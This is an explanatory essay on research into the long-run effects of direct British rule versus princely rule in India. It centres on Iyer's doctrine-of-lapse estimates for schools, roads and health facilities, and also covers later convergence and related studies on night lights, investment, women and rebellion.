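### How Iyer used the doctrine of lapse

Iyer used the doctrine of lapse, under which Dalhousie annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir, because it changed who governed a district for reasons unrelated to its land or people. Whether a ruler left a son was largely a matter of luck. Heirless deaths were also common, but the British had seldom used them to annex a state before Dalhousie arrived, so rulers had little warning.

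Iyer excluded everything the British had annexed before 1848, leaving 73 states that cover 181 modern districts. In eight of these states, the ruler died without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856. The British permanently annexed four of the eight (Satara, Jhansi, Nagpur and Sambalpur), which contained 16 of the group's 20 districts. Canning gave Ajaigarh back, the Company's directors refused to annex Karauli, and Orchha and Chhatarpur also stayed under princely rule. Among the other 65 states, Dalhousie annexed only Punjab, Awadh and Berar, which contained 18 of the group's 161 districts. The British therefore took over 80 per cent of the districts whose ruler died without a natural heir in this period, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

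Iyer then compared all 20 districts in the heirless group with the other 161, whether or not the British had annexed them. Moving Orchha or Karauli out of the heirless group would have brought back the original problem, because the British might have had their own reasons for not annexing those states.

After allowing for geography, the share of villages with a road was 13.4 percentage points lower in the heirless group. An heirless death did not always lead to annexation, but it raised the chance of direct rule by about 67 percentage points. Iyer therefore divided 13.4 by 0.67 to estimate that direct rule itself reduced the share of villages with a road by about 20 percentage points.

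Economists use a ruler's death without an heir as an *instrumental variable* for direct British rule. This method works only if such deaths affected later roads and schools solely by bringing in that rule. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) point out in *Colonial Persistence*, a review of such research, that historical knowledge can support this assumption but no statistical test can prove it.

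### Schools, health centres and roads

The table gives the difference in the percentage of villages with each facility, averaged over the censuses of 1981 and 1991. A minus sign means the percentage was lower in directly ruled districts. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant if its size, ignoring the sign, is at least about twice its standard error.

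| Facility | Average, % of villages | Simple difference | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 77.2 | −1.6 (3.2) | −1.1 (4.1) |
| Middle school | 24.9 | −4.6 (3.4) | −9.1 (3.7) |
| High school | 12.6 | −6.8 (4.0) | −6.5 (4.2) |
| Primary health centre | 4.2 | −2.4 (1.4) | −3.1 (1.3) |
| Health subcentre | 7.5 | −0.2 (1.7) | −5.3 (2.1) |
| Canal | 4.8 | −1.0 (1.4) | −4.3 (2.8) |
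| Road | 43.4 | +4.3 (6.5) | −19.8 (6.6) |

In the simple comparison, the two kinds of district look similar. After the correction, direct rule is associated with significantly fewer middle schools, health centres, health subcentres and roads. Iyer also found that it raised infant mortality in 1991 by 26.9 deaths per 1,000 births (standard error 10.5), against an average of 80. The poverty rate in 1993 was 12.3 percentage points higher (standard error 4.4).

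After the correction, the farming advantage of direct rule shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for yields is still about 9 per cent in favour of direct rule, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero or more than 20 per cent. Iyer concludes that the British took the best farmland and then invested less in the people who lived there.

### How far to trust the estimate

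The corrected figures depend heavily on four annexed states, of which Nagpur was by far the largest. In the uncorrected data, the share of villages with roads was 11.3 percentage points lower in districts the British annexed by lapse than in princely districts, and 9.7 points higher in districts they annexed for misrule, mostly in Awadh. Iyer's method in effect treats the shortage of roads in the lapse districts as a result of British rule, while attributing the better provision elsewhere to the British choice of which districts to annex. But if Nagpur and the other three had few roads for other reasons, such as forest or sparse settlement, the method would still attribute the shortage to British rule.

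Iyer ran several checks for problems like this. Leaving out Punjab, Awadh and Berar reduced the road gap only from 19.8 to 15.7 points. Leaving out Mysore and Travancore, probably the best-provided princely states, did not change the overall result. Iyer also looked at states whose rulers died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed on those grounds. If heirless deaths did harm by themselves, for example through disputed successions, these states should have fallen behind as well. For most facilities they had not. Iyer describes these results as insignificant, but the primary school figure was significantly lower, by 9.4 points (3.9), though this could be chance given the number of outcomes.

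Two other checks cast more doubt on the results. The four annexed states now belong to four different Indian states, so Iyer compared districts only with others in the same modern state. The road gap between the heirless group and the rest then fell from 13.4 points to 2.5, and the gap in middle schools from 6.1 to 2.8. Iyer also reassigned the heirless deaths at random, which produced gaps as large as the real ones 5 per cent of the time for all the facilities combined, 6 per cent for roads and 14 per cent for middle schools.

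The direction of Iyer's result is therefore more believable than its size. Direct rule probably did leave districts with fewer facilities, but the estimate that it lowered the share of villages with roads by twenty percentage points rests on only eight rulers who died without heirs.

### Did the fear of deposition make princes govern better?

Iyer thinks princes had better incentives than British officials. A typical state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general. District officers moved even more often, and in 1936 two out of three had been in their current post for under a year. A prince could expect to still be ruling when a new school or road brought benefits. He could also lose his throne if he governed badly, whereas the usual penalty for a bad district officer was a transfer.

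The threat of deposition was real, since the British deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in the data. When Iyer separated these states from the rest, districts in states where no ruler had been deposed did best. Averaged over all seven facilities, directly ruled districts were 8.5 points behind them (2.4), and districts in states where a ruler had been deposed were 5.6 points behind (2.5). The last two groups did not differ significantly.

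Iyer's results are good evidence that bad government had lasting effects, but weaker evidence that fear of the British prevented it. Every prince faced the same threat of deposition, so Iyer could not compare them with princes who did not. Deposition is also a crude measure of how a state was governed. Baroda counts as misgoverned because Northbrook deposed Malhar Rao in 1875, although it became one of the best-known reforming states under Malhar Rao's successor. But Ashton found that standards of government fell when the British cut back on intervention in the twentieth century, as we would expect if the threat had kept them up.

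In parts of British India, the government made landlords responsible for collecting the land revenue, and they kept their position as long as they paid. Elsewhere it collected the revenue from cultivators or whole villages. Within British India, the share of villages with roads was 26 percentage points higher in districts without landlords (5.9). In the princely states, the revenue system made no significant difference. Iyer suggests that landlords were like princes, except that nobody could remove them for governing badly.

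### Mysore, Baroda and Travancore

In the 1890s the princely states raised 3.42 rupees per head from their people, compared with 2.47 in British India. After the states paid their tribute to the British, they had 3.20 rupees per head to spend, compared with 2.69 in British India. But when Iyer allowed for tax revenue, the gap in facilities hardly changed. How governments spent the money seems to have mattered more than how much they raised.

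Some princely states began spending money on health and education early. Mysore was vaccinating people against smallpox by 1806. Travancore announced a policy of free primary education in 1817, while the Company made no comparable commitment to general education until 1854. Baroda introduced compulsory primary schooling in 1892, probably before anywhere else in India. The British did not pass a compulsory schooling law in the nearby Central Provinces until 1920. The India Forum (2021) also counts Mysore and Cochin among the parts of India most advanced in industry and education.

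Iyer gives dates for these policies but not school budgets, and the 1817 announcement in Travancore did not bring every child there into school. Literacy rates give some evidence that the policies had results. In 1911 only about 5 per cent of people in the districts Iyer studied could read and write, and the corrected estimate is that literacy was 3.5 percentage points lower under direct rule (1.8).

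Travancore, Mysore and Baroda are imperfect examples of princely government, because the British intervened in all three. John Munro, who had run Travancore as its diwan until 1814, was still the Resident there in 1817. British commissioners governed Mysore from 1831 to 1881. In Baroda, the British chose the boy who became its reforming ruler, and a minister they trusted governed while he grew up. Fenske and colleagues list the "compression of history" among the main criticisms of studies that link a colonial policy directly to the present. A study that labels Mysore simply as princely is open to this criticism, because it ignores fifty years of British administration.

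### How the gaps narrowed

*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir 2024) repeats the analysis with the 2001 and 2011 censuses. It covers the same facilities and uses the same correction for British selection. The table again gives differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Facility | 1961 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | −12.7 (6.7) | 0.0 (3.7) | +3.3 (3.3) | +5.4 (3.4) |
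| Middle school | −6.8 (3.5) | −8.8 (3.8) | −8.0 (4.8) | −0.6 (5.4) |
| High school | −3.7 (2.2) | −6.8 (4.1) | −4.2 (5.9) | −8.1 (6.3) |
| Primary health centre | No figure | −3.9 (1.5) | −0.7 (5.3) | −3.2 (6.0) |
| Health subcentre | No figure | −6.3 (3.3) | −5.0 (5.8) | −2.9 (5.9) |
| Road | −7.7 (9.2) | −20.4 (6.8) | −10.4 (8.4) | +0.6 (5.8) |

Iyer and Weir conclude that the gaps in schools, health centres and roads had closed by 2001 and were still closed in 2011, with no significant differences in either year. Access to canals did show a large gap in 2001, but by then the census figures included rivers. In the April 2026 podcast *The long shadow of British rule*, Phillips and Iyer (2026) give the later date, saying that the gaps had closed completely by 2011.

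The later date fits the figures better. In 2001 the estimated gap in middle schools was almost as large as in 1991, and it was no longer statistically significant mainly because the estimate had become less precise. The road gap had halved by 2001, and both gaps had practically disappeared by 2011.

The evidence on health is less clear. The estimated gap in health centres was nearly as wide in 2011 as in 1991, but much smaller relative to the share of villages with a centre, which had risen from 5 to 28 per cent. In the uncorrected comparison of the same districts for 2011, this share was still 8 percentage points lower under direct rule, a difference close to statistical significance.

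Iyer and Weir credit government programmes that aimed to give every area the same facilities. The Minimum Needs Program of the 1970s aimed to provide a primary school and safe water within a mile of every village, and a paved road to every village of more than 1,000 people. It also introduced the system of health centres and subcentres. A national rural road-building programme followed in 2000, and the National Rural Health Mission in 2005 directed money to states with poor health.

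To support this account, Iyer and Weir compare landlord and non-landlord districts within British India. The government subsidised fertiliser for every farmer, without favouring the districts that used least, and the gap in fertiliser use grew from 17 to 27 kilograms per hectare. The gap in irrigation closed, and they cite a programme to finish local canal networks. But that programme began in 1997, and their graph shows that the gap had closed in the early 1990s.

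The health mission of 2005 also came too late to close any gap by 2001. The timing of the Minimum Needs Program fits much better, especially for primary schools, where the gap had closed by 1981. The gap was also bound to narrow somewhat as schools spread, since 88 per cent of villages had a primary school by 2011, which left little room for a large difference. The policy explanation is plausible, but Iyer and Weir did not trace how much money each district received.

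### Night lights and private investment

Jha and Talathi (2021), in *Impact of Colonial Institutions on Economic Growth and Development in India*, used satellite measurements of night-time light to compare incomes, because India had no district income figures for the period they studied. Across 412 districts, those once under direct rule had 39 per cent less light per head in 1993 than former princely districts. With Iyer's correction, the gap was 47 to 49 per cent. Directly ruled districts also grew 1.84 per cent a year more slowly from 1993 to 2013, after allowing for their starting levels. The gap was smaller by 2019 but had not closed. The main finding remained in the published version (Jha and Talathi, 2024).

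Light per head is hard to interpret here because directly ruled districts were more crowded. They averaged 279 people per square kilometre in Iyer's data, compared with 169 in the princely districts. If both kinds of district had been equally bright per square kilometre, the directly ruled ones would still have had about 39 per cent less light per head. Jha and Talathi write that their results also hold for light per square kilometre. But Castelló-Climent and colleagues, who used that measure in a study of education, found no significant effect of having been in a princely state. They also drew district boundaries differently and controlled for education, so the two studies are hard to compare directly.

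Much of the gap in night-time lights came from directly ruled districts with landlords. Those without landlords were much closer to the princely districts. This agrees with Iyer's finding on roads, and suggests that the British choice of revenue system did more lasting damage than British administration itself.

Private companies also seem to have preferred the former princely states. Kundu and Vats (2021), in *What Explains the Geographic Variation in Corporate Investment?*, used a database of investment projects that firms had announced since the mid-1990s. Within the same modern state, projects in directly ruled districts were 8.8 per cent smaller than those in former princely districts. When they compared projects that the same firm had announced in the same year in neighbouring districts on either side of an old border, those on the directly ruled side were 10.8 per cent smaller.

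Kundu and Vats (2025), in *The Geography of Corporate Investment*, report the same estimates but explain them differently. In 2021 they argued that the British had destroyed the Indian cotton industry in the areas they ruled, and that princes who feared deposition had built more capable governments. They supported the second claim with evidence that road projects ran 10.2 per cent later in directly ruled districts than in neighbouring princely ones. In 2025 they dropped this claim and relied on the destruction of the cotton industry. They now stress that the two kinds of district had similar schools, electricity supplies, court delays and levels of trust in officials. In their view, weavers whose trade had collapsed stopped passing on their skills, and low-caste families in those places still get less education.

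The cotton explanation has a serious problem with dates. Kundu and Vats argue that the British had less reason to damage Indian cotton after about 1800, when cheap American cotton became available, and they find the harm concentrated in districts annexed before then. But when they use Iyer's cases of rulers who died without heirs, they also find lower investment in districts annexed after 1847, which the destruction of an industry before 1800 cannot explain. Their history is also doubtful, because they describe Indian cotton as long-staple when most of it was short-staple.

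A study of a single border reached the opposite conclusion about prosperity. For part of its length, the Narmada River in central India separated British territory from princely states. Colleoni (2024), in *The long-term welfare effects of colonial institutions*, compared villages on the two banks and found that people on the formerly British side were better off on average in 2015, though wealth was less equally shared. There was no such gap where both banks had been under the same kind of government. Colleoni attributes the difference to secure property rights and predictable taxes, which attracted private investment, above all in a major railway.

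Both findings could be correct. Kundu and Vats average over many borders, while Colleoni studies one where the British side got a trunk railway. Most of British India did not get one, and a railway company's choice of route is weak evidence of how well the British ran schools.

### Women, inequality and rebellion

Women seem to have done better under direct rule. In *British Colonialism and Women Empowerment in India*, Nandwani and Roychowdhury corrected for selective annexation, as Iyer did, and found women in formerly British areas better off on almost every measure, including employment, freedom of movement and a say in household decisions. The results on movement and decisions are more convincing than the result on employment. Women in India often take paid work because their families are poor, so higher employment could simply reflect the poverty Iyer found in the same areas.

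Legal reform may be part of the explanation. Basis Point Insight's *Did British Rule Leave Indian Women Better Off in the Long Run?* notes that directly ruled districts went through colonial legal reforms while many princely states kept their traditional systems. Fenske and colleagues cite Roy and Tam's finding that British measures against child marriage lowered it for much of the twentieth century, despite an initial backlash. Colonial laws could therefore help women even though the government built few middle schools.

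The evidence on inequality conflicts. Iyer writes that consumption was more equal in the princely districts, but the estimates in the paper's table show significantly less inequality under direct rule in 1983 and 1993. Iyer and Weir also cite recent work that found less land inequality and less inequality between castes in directly ruled areas, including a study of Hyderabad by Varun K. But on the Narmada, Colleoni found more inequality on the British side. These studies measure different things. A railway can make some families rich without changing who owns the land, and household spending may not reflect either the new wealth or the distribution of land.

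Researchers also disagree about how princely rule relates to the Maoist rebellion, an armed left-wing movement that has been strongest in the forests of central and eastern India. Shivaji Mukherjee (2018), in *Historical legacies of colonial indirect rule*, connects the rebellion to princely rule in Chhattisgarh, where many of the rebels have been based. Verghese and Teitelbaum, who studied districts across the country, found more violence where British influence had been stronger. Mukherjee chose Chhattisgarh because it showed the effects of princely rule especially clearly, so the pattern there may not hold elsewhere. The national study groups Chhattisgarh's small forest states with places as different as Mysore and Baroda, which can obscure regional differences.
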